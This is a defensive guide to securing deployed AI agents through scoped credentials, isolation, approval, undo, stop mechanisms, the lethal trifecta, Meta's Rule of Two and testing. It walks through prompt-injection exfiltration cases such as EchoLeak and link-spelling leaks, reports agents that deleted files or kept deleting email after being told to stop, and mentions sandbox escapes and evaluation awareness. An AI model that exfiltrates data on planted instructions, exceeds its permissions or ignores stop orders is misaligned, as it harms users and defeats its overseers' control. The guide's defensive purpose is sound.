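Each agent should have its own identity, meaning an account and keys that no person or other agent uses. If the question-answering bot and the refund agent share an account, the log can't show which one opened a customer's record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any key that isn't in it. CERT-In advises giving each run a limited identity that soon expires, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*.

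Credentials should also give an agent access only to what its task requires. When a customer asks about one order, the application could issue a credential that opens only that order and expires after ten minutes. An agent that misreads the request or follows an attacker's instructions then can't open any other customer's order. The narrow scope probably matters more than the short lifetime, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and no usable credential expires that fast. But expiry makes old tokens in forgotten files harmless, and the PocketOS agent found such a token.

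It is better still if the agent never sees the credential, which the software that runs the tool can hold and add to each call. Any key the agent reads becomes part of its prompt and may be copied along with it. Blocking the coding assistant's access to the files would have worked in all ten sessions, whereas a warning in one session would not have protected the next. A leaked key also has to be replaced, not just deleted from the file, because CERT-In saw agents recover the same exposed credential and use it again in separate operations.

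Software should check permissions at every call. In another of the agencies' invented examples, a support agent keeps relying on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker who has compromised its scheduling component uses those permissions to reach customer accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

At the shop, refusing refunds above the price paid would stop the €4,900 refund. For each refund, the payment software could also confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and has not already been refunded. None of these checks would stop a €49 refund for a kettle that arrived intact. Checking permissions also cannot stop an action they allow. The PocketOS token allowed deletion, so checking it again would have changed nothing.

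### Isolation and allowed lists

Isolated execution means running an agent, and any code it writes, where they can't reach other systems. Telling an agent to stay in one place doesn't isolate it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding assistant to work on copies and leave the original files alone. One of the test copies contained 614 folders that were pointers to the live files. The assistant followed the pointers while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. The only source is the developer's since-deleted Reddit post, but the mechanism is plausible. A separate machine with no connection to the originals would have protected them.

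CERT-In recommends blocking all outbound traffic that a task doesn't need, and enforcing this in the network rather than by instructing the model. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Correctly configured isolation can still fail. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, so a valuable or dangerous system also needs monitoring.

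An agent that works on live systems can't be fully isolated from them. The refund agent has to reach the payment system, so the shop needs a list of allowed tools and destinations. The list might allow two tools, one to look up an order and one to pay a refund, and connections only to the order database, the payment system and the model's provider. Allowing a very general tool defeats the purpose of the list, because an agent that can run any command can use every program on the machine. Somebody also has to update the list, or it will allow tools and destinations the agent no longer needs.

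### Approval and its limits

Suppose the shop's agent carries out 400 actions a day, 0.1% of its actions are wrong, and 5% are irreversible. The expected number of irreversible errors is 400 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.02 a day, or about one every 50 days. If a person has to approve every irreversible action and catches 70% of the wrong ones, the expected number falls to 0.006 a day, or about one every 167 days.

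| Share of wrong actions that reviewers catch | Days per irreversible error if 5% of actions are irreversible | Days per irreversible error if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 250 |
| 30% | 71 | 357 |
| 70% | 167 | 833 |
| 90% | 500 | 2,500 |

The calculation assumes that irreversible actions go wrong as often as others, and that the error rate, the workload and the reviewers' alertness stay constant. The results are averages. If errors are independent, an agent without reviewers has a 63% chance of making at least one irreversible error in its first 50 days. But real errors often come in groups. For example, an agent that misreads the returns policy may misapply it to every customer that day. An attacker can also cause the same error many times.

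The assumption about alertness is probably the weakest. A reviewer at this shop would see 20 requests a day, and only one request in 1,000 would be bad. People tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching pictures for a type of object missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30% of the time when one in 100 did. Bad refunds would be ten times rarer, so a 70% catch rate may be optimistic.

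There is some evidence from AI work too. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. At that rate, approval could easily become a habit, though the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests may well have been harmless. In its August account, the company says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. These reviewers weren't approving an agent's actions, but they too had to pick out real problems from a stream of alerts.

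Asking for fewer approvals should help. At 30 seconds per action, a reviewer would need 3 hours and 20 minutes a day to check all 400 actions, but only 10 minutes to check the 20 irreversible ones. Meta's "Rule of Two" reserves human supervision for agents that combine several risky features. Each approval request should show the reviewer the order, the price and the courier's note, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. The agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

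### Undo and limits on damage

Making actions reversible can prevent more irreversible errors than reviewing them. If the shop cuts the share of irreversible actions from 5% to 1%, it can expect one irreversible error every 250 days without a reviewer. If the share stays at 5% and a reviewer catches 70% of errors, it can expect one every 167 days. To reduce the share, the shop could hold refunds until the evening, mark records as deleted but keep them for a month, and save the old address whenever the agent enters a new one.

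Backups should be stored where the agent's account can't delete them. PocketOS's most recent backups were on the volume that the agent erased, and the developer on Reddit had no copy outside the damaged machine. An undo feature helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. With a 48-hour window, a deletion on Friday evening becomes permanent on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. Undo also can't retrieve personal data that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

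Limits on spending and on the number of actions reduce the damage when an error repeats. A limit of 100 deletions an hour would have saved nearly all of the developer's 48,218 files. It would not have helped PocketOS, where a single call deleted everything, so a limit should count the records affected as well as the calls. The refund agent also needs two limits. A limit of €50 per refund prevents a single large mistake but still lets an attacker request 200 refunds of €50, worth €10,000 in total. A limit of €1,000 a day would stop the attacker after 20 refunds.

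### Stopping an agent and tracing its actions

An agent can keep acting after a user types an order to stop, because the model processes the order as more text. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. The agent had worked well on a test account, but in her real inbox it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop.

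A reliable stop mechanism works from outside the model, by ending the agent's process and cancelling its credentials. Several employees should be able to use it, including at weekends. No person can react within nine seconds, so fast and destructive actions also need an automatic stop. In its test environments, Anthropic now uses a monitor that blocks suspected escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. CERT-In recommends stopping an agent automatically when it touches someone else's systems or credentials, and giving an independent person the power to end the run.

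Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. If the refund agent has paid a customer but not yet marked the order as refunded, it may pay again when it restarts. The shop should therefore try the stop mechanism on a test system in the middle of a refund and check the records afterwards.

Logs should show which agent acted, what it called and with what values, which customer's request it was handling, and who approved the action. The agent must not be able to alter them. The agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates but also has permission to delete firewall logs, and does so when a malicious insider asks it to "clean up". CERT-In recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days. That would be long enough to cover the Australian intrusion, which OpenAI discovered about two months later, but logs shorten such delays only if a person or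 program checks them.

Logs should also identify the person responsible for each agent. The procurement agent's logs would have shown that a trusted account approved the payments, but not who should have noticed that its access was too broad. The shop's inventory should already name this person, so the shop can add the name to every log entry. If that person leaves the company and nobody takes over, the shop should switch the agent off.

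## When several risk factors meet in one deployment

A refund agent reads text written by strangers, can open every customer's orders and pays out money. An assessor who examined these features one at a time would underestimate the danger, because each increases the risk from the others.

In the first section's invented example, public access and customer records together raised an internal tool's expected loss from €100 to €50,000 a year. Public access alone would raise it to €1,000 and the records alone to €5,000, so adding the two increases to the original €100 would give only €5,900.

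Two risk factors together can also allow attacks that neither allows alone. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) lists ten features that determine how secure an agent is, including its input sources, its memory and the actions it may take. It advises security teams to judge these features together as well as separately, since a weakness in one can undo the strength of another.

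### Four pairs that create new attacks

The first pair is outside text and personal data. An assistant that reads strangers' emails but can't open anything private has nothing to leak. If it can also search private files, an attacker can email it instructions to find one and send the contents out. Microsoft (2025) lists several ways the data can get out, including images that a browser loads automatically, links that a user might click and tools that publish text. An attacker may also learn one bit of information from whether the assistant calls a tool, and about 30 such signals are enough to convey a nine-digit phone number.

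Willison (2026) describes a similar attack on Claude, whose web tool could open only certain addresses, including links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with links for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following them. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. To stop this kind of attack, the deployer has to block every route by which data could leave while private data is in the prompt.

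An AI system that reads outside text and can take actions is dangerous even without access to private data. Hayum and colleagues give the example of a web page that makes a purchasing agent accept grossly inflated prices. The control is to take the deciding value from a source that outsiders can't edit, for example by reading a price ceiling from the buyer's own order system.

Price limits don't block every unwanted action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring software subscription so it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be allowed, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a new contract. The software that enforces the limits therefore also has to check that the action is part of the agent's assigned task.

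Unchecked weights become more dangerous when the model can act. A backdoored summariser can write a false summary, but the same model with a tool that runs commands could delete files. A filter that looks for planted instructions probably wouldn't recognise the backdoor's trigger. Rescorla describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. Isolation and a short list of allowed actions limit that damage if ordinary software enforces them. RAND lists self-hosted and open-weight models without strong isolation among the common points of failure.

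Public access combined with personal data lets a stranger request one person's record after another, as Carroll and Curry could have done at McHire. A permission check on every record prevents this. But a public service can expose data even if the public can't read anything through it. Willison describes a 2025 flaw at Salesforce, which makes software for tracking customers. A stranger could type instructions into a public enquiry form, and when an employee later asked the AI assistant about that enquiry, the assistant could send other people's email addresses to the stranger's server. A permission check would not have helped, because the employee was allowed to see those addresses. The form's text needed the same precautions as an email from a stranger.

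### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- The system has access to private data.
- It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning that text or images controlled by an attacker can reach the model.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. When researchers reported such flaws, suppliers usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave, which tends to reduce the system's usefulness the least.

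A user can combine several risk factors by accident. For example, one tool reads email, another opens the company's files and a third fetches web pages. Each may come from a different supplier, and no supplier can prevent the user from connecting all three.

### EchoLeak

The 2025 EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot involved all three conditions. Copilot answered employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats, so it had access to private data. Anyone could send an employee an email, so Copilot was also exposed to untrusted content. Data could leave through Copilot's reply, because the employee's browser automatically loaded any images in it.

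Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how researchers at Aim Security made the attack work. They sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary subject, its search could retrieve the email along with internal documents. Copilot then put sensitive information into an image's address, and the browser sent that information when it requested the image, without the employee clicking anything. The researchers had also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so its reply gave no sign of the attack.

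Microsoft had several safeguards. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but the email read like a request to a colleague and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from replies, but it missed links written in certain ways. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites.

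If each of three safeguards independently stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all of them. But the researchers who found the Copilot flaw could study each safeguard separately until they found a gap, and once they had a gap in every one, their attack no longer depended on luck. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they spent about three months working out how Copilot operated.

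Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to repair it in April but found further problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

Drawing on public reports, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes two changes by Microsoft. The company began removing certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, which makes it harder to plant the attacker's address. It also reportedly let organisations keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. This second change removes one of the three conditions, because a question about an internal project no longer brings a stranger's email into the same prompt. However, Copilot may then miss a relevant message from a customer.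 Reddy and Gujral also compare defences, though they did not test them. They expect strict limits on outgoing connections to stop the final theft, but they do not expect labels on outside text to do so.

Blocking one route for data theft may leave another open. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a later flaw that let data out through Bing's image search, another trusted Microsoft service. The victim had to click a link, and Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

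Other companies have made similar mistakes with approved addresses. Willison reports that Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers then registered. Anthropic's list for its Claude Cowork agent included the company's own file service, so an attacker with an account there could collect whatever the agent uploaded. Before approving an address, a deployer should ask whether an outsider could read anything sent there, even if a trusted company owns the address.

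### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea but also covers attacks that cause damage without stealing anything.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | A way to send data out | [C] It can change state or communicate externally |
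| What to do | Remove at least one condition | Allow no more than two in a session, or supervise the agent |

"Change state" means altering something, such as a booking or a file. A session lasts as long as the model works from the same growing prompt. Meta intends the limit to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, a person should approve its actions, or there should be some other reliable check.

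Meta gives an example of each permitted pair of risk factors. A travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking. A research assistant browses freely, but in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A coding agent can change live systems but reads only material from trusted authors.

An agent can also switch from one pair of risk factors to another. It might browse the web first, then lose all outside communication before it opens internal files. The switch has to be one-way because any instructions it picked up from the web are still in the prompt.

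Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because his own trifecta covers only data theft. He later objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state "safe". For example, an agent that reads suppliers' emails and orders stock could do harm without access to private data, because an email might make it order 10,000 kettles.

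One of the rule's creators replied that the rule is a minimum that doesn't make an agent secure by itself, and that [B] covers any sensitive system, including those that hold no private data. An agent without [B] may act freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta agreed that the word "safe" was misleading and changed the label to "lower risk".

This covers the kettle example only if the shop classifies its ordering system as sensitive. If a developer considers ordering routine, the agent appears to have only two properties and passes. It is safest to count a system as sensitive whenever a wrong change to it would cause a greater loss than the organisation is willing to accept.

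### Where the rules are too coarse

Both rules use yes-or-no conditions, so an assistant that can see one delivery date counts the same as one that can open every medical record. Anyone applying them still has to ask how much an attacker could reach.

The limit per session can also give false assurance if an agent has a memory. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page, saves a note and starts a new session with access to private files. If it reads the note, the attacker's instructions may re-enter the prompt. Hayum and colleagues warn that any storage an agent writes to and later reads can prolong an attack.

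Neither rule covers model weights that haven't been checked for backdoors. Meta's coding agent reads only trusted text, but a backdoor in its model could still lead it to damage live systems. Meta also excludes ordinary mistakes and excessive privileges from its rule, and these were the problem at PocketOS.

Meta's exception for supervised agents depends on the supervisor refusing dangerous requests. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic calculated that its auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow an action, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous requests. Human approval is therefore a weak reason to let an agent have all three properties, at least when requests are frequent.

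The rules can also exclude products that people want, such as an email assistant, which has to read strangers' messages, search the user's inbox and send replies. Meta concedes that its rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

Some evidence suggests that the best agents may not need such strict limits. Willison reports that in tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, all 720 indirect injection attempts failed against three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts covered 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to about 4% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part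 of the job.

For now, an agent with all three properties is easier to justify when the worst outcome is minor than when it would expose thousands of people's data. The choice can also differ between users. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits the outgoing requests ChatGPT can make. OpenAI's security chief recommends it for people at higher risk and acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful.

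### A clinic's assistant, redesigned

Hayum and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a hospital's database agent steal patients' information. Suppose a clinic with 20,000 patients plans an assistant that reads patients' emails and website messages, searches medical records, looks up medicines on the web, answers questions and changes bookings. The model runs on the clinic's own server, but the clinic downloaded a version that a stranger had fine-tuned on medical text. This design contains all four dangerous pairs and all three of Meta's properties.

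The clinic should first see which factors it can remove or weaken:

1. It drops web access. Staff download medicine leaflets into a local folder once a month instead. This removes both a source of outside text and an exit, though a leaflet may be a month out of date.
2. It replaces the stranger's model with the original developer's release and checks the hash. The new model could still have a backdoor, but the clinic no longer has to trust an unknown person.
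3. It accepts messages only from patients who have logged in to its website.
4. It splits the assistant into a booking part and a records part, which share no memory or accounts.

The booking part reads a patient's message and chooses one of three actions: move a booking, cancel it or pass the message to staff. Ordinary software identifies the patient from the login and gives it only that patient's bookings and the free times, so even a persuasive message can change only the sender's bookings. The booking part can't open medical records.

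The part of the deployment that handles records is read-only. A clinician opens one patient's record, and the model can search that record and draft a reply to the patient's message. The clinician checks the draft and sends it. The software addresses the reply to the patient whose record is open, so the model can't choose the recipient. The screen shows plain text and doesn't load images or links.

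The records part still receives outside text, since it reads patients' messages and letters from other hospitals, but an instruction hidden in one patient's record can't make the model open anybody else's. OpenAI points out that by the time someone approves an outgoing message, the model has already read sensitive data, which might leave by another route. The clinic therefore has to limit what the model reads as well as what it sends. The software ends the model's access when the clinician closes the record, following Microsoft's advice to remove an agent's privileges after each use.

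A cancelled scan could harm a patient, which makes the booking system sensitive, so the booking part may still have all three properties under Meta's definition. The identity check is reliable enough to protect other patients, but it doesn't confirm that the sender meant to cancel. The clinic therefore needs controls for unintended cancellations and for the other remaining risks.

| What remains | Controls | Residual risk | Owner |
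|---|---|---|---|
| The booking part acts without approval | Staff handle urgent appointments; the software texts the patient and holds a cancelled slot for 24 hours | A patient overlooks the text and loses the slot | Practice manager |
| Someone may use a patient's account | Second proof of identity at login | A relative with the patient's phone reads a reply | Practice manager |
| Outside text can distort a draft | The screen shows the source passages next to the draft | A busy clinician sends wrong advice | Medical director |
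| The weights may contain a backdoor | No outbound connections; tests after every update | A trigger makes the model leave out an allergy | Medical director |
| The records are sensitive | A permission check and a log entry for each record | A fault in the check exposes other patients' records | Clinic director |

The owner should be the person who answers for the harm, even if someone else runs the control. The IT department tests the weights, but the medical director has to decide whether the clinic can accept the chance of a missing allergy. OpenAI also advises recording what would trigger a new review. For the clinic, that would include a new tool, a new source of text or a new version of the model.

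### Redesign compared with adding controls

The clinic could instead keep its original design and add every available control, including filters, warnings in the prompt, restricted connections and approval of every action. Suppose planted text has a 20% chance each year of causing a theft from the unprotected original, and the controls together prevent 90% of these thefts. For the redesign, suppose planted text succeeds as often as in the unprotected original, and a fault in the permission check has a 0.1% chance of exposing every record. (All of these figures are invented.)

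| Design | Yearly chance of a theft | Patients affected | Expected number of patients affected a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no added controls | 20% | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Original with every control | 2% | 20,000 | 400 |
| Redesign: planted text | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Redesign: faulty permission check | 0.1% | 20,000 | 20 |

The redesign reduces the expected number of patients affected from 400 to about 20, even though planted text works ten times as often as in the fully controlled original. To match this, the original's controls would have to prevent 99.5% of thefts instead of 90%. EchoLeak gives reason to doubt they would, because a persistent attacker can look for a gap in each control separately.

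The redesign may also take less staff time. Suppose the clinic gets 300 messages a day, 120 of them only about bookings, and staff take 30 seconds to check a booking and a minute to check a reply. In the original design with every control, they have to check all 300, which takes four hours a day. In the redesign, they check the 180 replies, which takes three hours, and any urgent bookings.

In exchange, the clinic has to build and maintain two systems and loses some useful features. The records part can't answer questions about several patients at once, such as who is overdue for a blood test. An ordinary database search could answer that question, but not every question a clinician might ask.

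If the clinic added an injection filter to the redesign and it stopped 90% of successful attacks by planted text, the expected number of patients affected would fall only from 20.2 to 20.02. Nearly all the remaining risk of theft comes from the permission check, so the clinic would do better to spend the money on testing that check.

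## How to test the controls and decide whether to approve the deployment

In the clinic's redesign, most of the risk of theft depends on a single permission check. Confirming that the check works, and not just that it appears in the design document, requires trying to get past it. A tester might log in as one patient and ask for another patient's bookings, then log in as a clinician, open one record and try to make the model search another.

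METR's stolen key is an example of how much the evidence from documents can differ from the evidence from tests. The design of METR's application included a login, but a flaw had disabled it. Documents are still useful because testers can learn from them what to attack and which employees can switch a control off.

### Evidence for each risk factor

External exposure has two rows below because connections and planted text need different tests.

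| Risk factor | Test | Who runs it | Passing result | Common false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External exposure: connections | Scan from outside; log in with no key, a wrong key and a cancelled key; exceed the request and spending limits | Someone outside the team that runs the service | The service refuses every attempt and enforces the limits on time | The tester's own address is on an approved list |
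| External exposure: outside text | Plant instructions in reviews, emails and files, and revise them after each failure | Independent testers who know the design | The logs contain no forbidden tool call | The testers used only published attacks, or read only the final reply |
| Unvetted weights | Hash the file that the live server loads; compare its behaviour with the original model's | Security staff, not the person who downloaded it | The hash matches and nobody finds an unexplained difference | Someone hashed the downloaded copy, but the server loads another file |
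| Unknown training data | Ask the supplier for its sources; trace 20 of the organisation's own documents to whoever added them | The assessor and the data's owner | The supplier lists its sources and all 20 documents have a known origin | The supplier certifies that it knows of no poisoning |
| Personal data | Request one user's records from another user's account; search logs and backups for an invented customer after the deletion date | A tester with ordinary user accounts | Neither user sees the other's records, and no trace of the invented customer remains | The tester asked the model what it could see |
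| Autonomous action | Send forbidden requests straight to each tool; stop the agent halfway through a task; restore a deleted record | Operations staff who did not build the agent | The tools refuse, the agent stops and the record comes back | The model declined to make the request, so nothing tested the tool |

The false pass in the last row is easy to miss. If a tester asks the refund agent for €4,900 and it refuses, the test shows how the model responded but doesn't check the payment software, which never received a request. To test the limit, the tester has to send the request directly to the payment software from the agent's account. The result then remains valid when the shop changes models, as long as nobody changes the payment software.

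No test in the table can show that a supplier's training data was clean, so the assessor has to judge a written argument for that factor. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an organisation that deploys a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. The organisation may, for example, give the reason that no other supplier offers the component.

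ETSI requires testing before deployment but only recommends independent testers. A small business could have an employee who didn't build the system run most of these tests, and pay a specialist only for those that attack the system with planted text.

### How to read a clean result

Suppose testers plant instructions in 300 courier's notes and none causes a forbidden refund. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A higher success rate would make this result even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

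One success in 300 attempts raises the bound only to about 1.6%, but a working attack matters more than the percentage. The testers should find out why it worked before anyone calculates a rate.

The trials also have to be independent. If ten attacks are run thirty times each and fail in all 300 trials, those ten attacks probably don't work. But ten is a small sample of what an attacker might try, and ten failures are consistent with up to 26% of similar attacks working. Even 300 different attacks support the bound only for attacks of the same kind. If all of them were sentences in courier's notes, the result gives no information about instructions hidden in a photograph of a broken kettle.

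A team under pressure might repeat the whole test after each failure without fixing anything. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one round of 300 trials, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one round in ten, so the approver should see the results of every round.

The bound is more trustworthy for ordinary mistakes than for attacks, because the shop can test the agent on 300 randomly chosen past refund requests but can't take a random sample of future attacks.

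### Testers who adapt to the defence

Testers should revise their attacks after each failure, because CAISI found that attacks designed for a particular agent work far more often than ready-made ones. The shop's testers therefore need the agent's standing instructions, its list of tools and any filter settings, much of which a persistent attacker could work out. Their report should give the hours they spent and the methods they tried, since finding nothing in an afternoon is much weaker evidence of security than finding nothing in three weeks.

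Testers can also use AI to search for attacks. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October 2026 the three US agencies advised operators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before use, and their monitors too. They warned against using AI attackers where an action outside the test could harm critical systems. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate very capable agents, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that deployers can apply the same practices.

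### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in live use, which makes the result weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal signals suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

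OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what an evaluation is looking for. Models that did this often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The shop can therefore use such tests to choose between two models, but it shouldn't assume the failure rate will be the same with customers.

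Monitoring the live system only partly makes up for this. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real orders and mixing planted notes with ordinary ones. It should also give more weight to tests that don't involve the model, such as the direct request for €4,900.

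### The approval decision

Good results still leave some risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 refunds a day averaging €8 each, and made no mistakes on 300 past requests chosen at random. Its error rate could still be as high as 1%, or one wrong refund a day, which would cost €2,920 a year. An attacker could take the agent's daily limit of €1,000, so a theft that began on Saturday and went unnoticed until Monday could cost up to €3,000. The owner can compare these amounts with the cost of having employees do the work, which at three minutes a refund would take five hours a day. (The figures are invented.)

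A written approval for this agent could be four sentences long:

- The shop accepts a loss of up to €2,920 a year from ordinary mistakes and up to €3,000 from a single theft.
- The head of customer service owns this risk and can switch the agent off.
- The agent may pay at most €50 per refund and €1,000 a day, may open only the asking customer's orders and may not edit addresses.
- The approval expires after six months, or sooner if one of the changes listed below occurs.

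The shop should meet the conditions before launch. If it launches with a promise to remove the agent's access to addresses next quarter, it runs the riskier system until then and could easily forget to make the change.

The owner should refuse approval if a test failed and nobody can explain why, or if the organisation could neither absorb nor repair the worst outcome. The owner should also withhold approval of the personnel department's summariser until the department replaces the model it got from an unknown source.

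An approval needs an expiry date because attackers improve even when the deployment stays the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the simulation doesn't show that the models could evade a capable security team. Even so, an approval that assumed the network was too difficult for automated attackers could have become outdated within months. Six months is a reasonable limit for an agent that pays out money, and a year may be reasonable for an internal summariser.

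### Changes that reopen the approval

Some changes should reopen the decision before the approval expires:

- A new model version. The shop should repeat both the ordinary requests and the planted-text attacks, because a better model may still be easier to manipulate. ETSI recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new model.
- A new tool or permission. The assessor should send forbidden requests to the tool and check whether it gives private data a new way out.
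- A new data source. The assessor should find out who can write to it and whether it contains personal data.
- A new user group. If the shop lets people without accounts use the agent, its permission checks no longer have a reliable identity to work with.
- A new supplier term or subcontractor. The supplier may now keep prompts for longer or send them to another company.
- An incident or a near miss. The October practices define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. National Law Review notes that they exclude actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, but the shop should reopen its approval after those too.

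Reopening an approval doesn't always mean repeating every test. If a supplier extends its retention period from 30 to 90 days, the shop has to reconsider the risk to personal data but doesn't need to retest the refund limits.

A provider may change a hosted model without telling anyone, so the shop should ask for access to a fixed version. ETSI recommends that developers offer fixed versions, as well as early access to new ones for testing. ETSI (2026) also considers one-off audits insufficient for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for continuous, automated assessment. A simpler option for a small shop is to send forbidden requests to a test copy of its payment software every night.

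### Releasing the agent in stages

Tests can't reproduce everything that customers will do, so the shop should increase what the agent may do gradually.

1. The agent works on a test system with invented customers. The shop watches for tool calls unrelated to the task and connections to unexpected addresses. It can also plant a fake password outside the agent's permitted area and raise an alarm if anything uses it.
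2. The agent drafts refunds for real requests, and employees decide. The shop records how often they change a draft and how long they spend on each one, because someone who approves a refund in two seconds hasn't checked it.
3. The agent pays refunds for 10% of customers, up to a total of €300 a day. An employee reads every payment the same day and looks for wrong amounts, refused tool calls and repeated requests from one account.
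4. The agent serves all customers within its full limits. An employee reads 20 random payments a day, and software watches the total refunded, the bill for the model and the number of complaints.

It is better to set a number of cases for each stage than a number of weeks. At ten refunds a day, stage 3 would take 30 days to produce 300 cases. Starting with half the customers would produce them in six days but put five times as much money at risk each day.

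The shop also needs to decide in advance which events would move the agent back a stage. For example, one refund to the wrong customer might return it to drafting. According to the October practices, operators should check that an agent's monitors, logs, allowed list and stop mechanism all work before restarting it after an incident.

Slow changes are harder to notice than sudden ones, and ETSI recommends monitoring for both. Suppose the agent grants 60% of refund requests at launch and one percentage point more each month. Month-to-month comparisons would never look alarming, but after a year the agent would be granting 72%. The shop should compare each month's approval rate with the rate in stage 3, when an employee was reading every payment.

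### Standards an assessor can use

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) became the basis for the ETSI standard, EN 304 223. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (January 2026) said that the government would soon update the code to match the standard, so an assessor should work from ETSI's text.

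NIST (2026) outlined its control overlays for AI in January. It planned to publish drafts of the general volume and the predictive AI volume by the end of June, and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, its project page still listed only that outline and a concept paper from August 2025. The outline includes sample text for controls such as least privilege, but NIST has not yet published the volumes on generative AI and agents, which the shop would need.

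The Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit, maintains the CIS Controls, a list of 153 ordinary IT safeguards. Every organisation starts with the same 56 and adds others if it holds sensitive data or expects skilled attackers. The center's 2026 companion guides apply the CIS Controls to AI, including agents and MCP connections.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve a level of cybersecurity that suits the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoned data and models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

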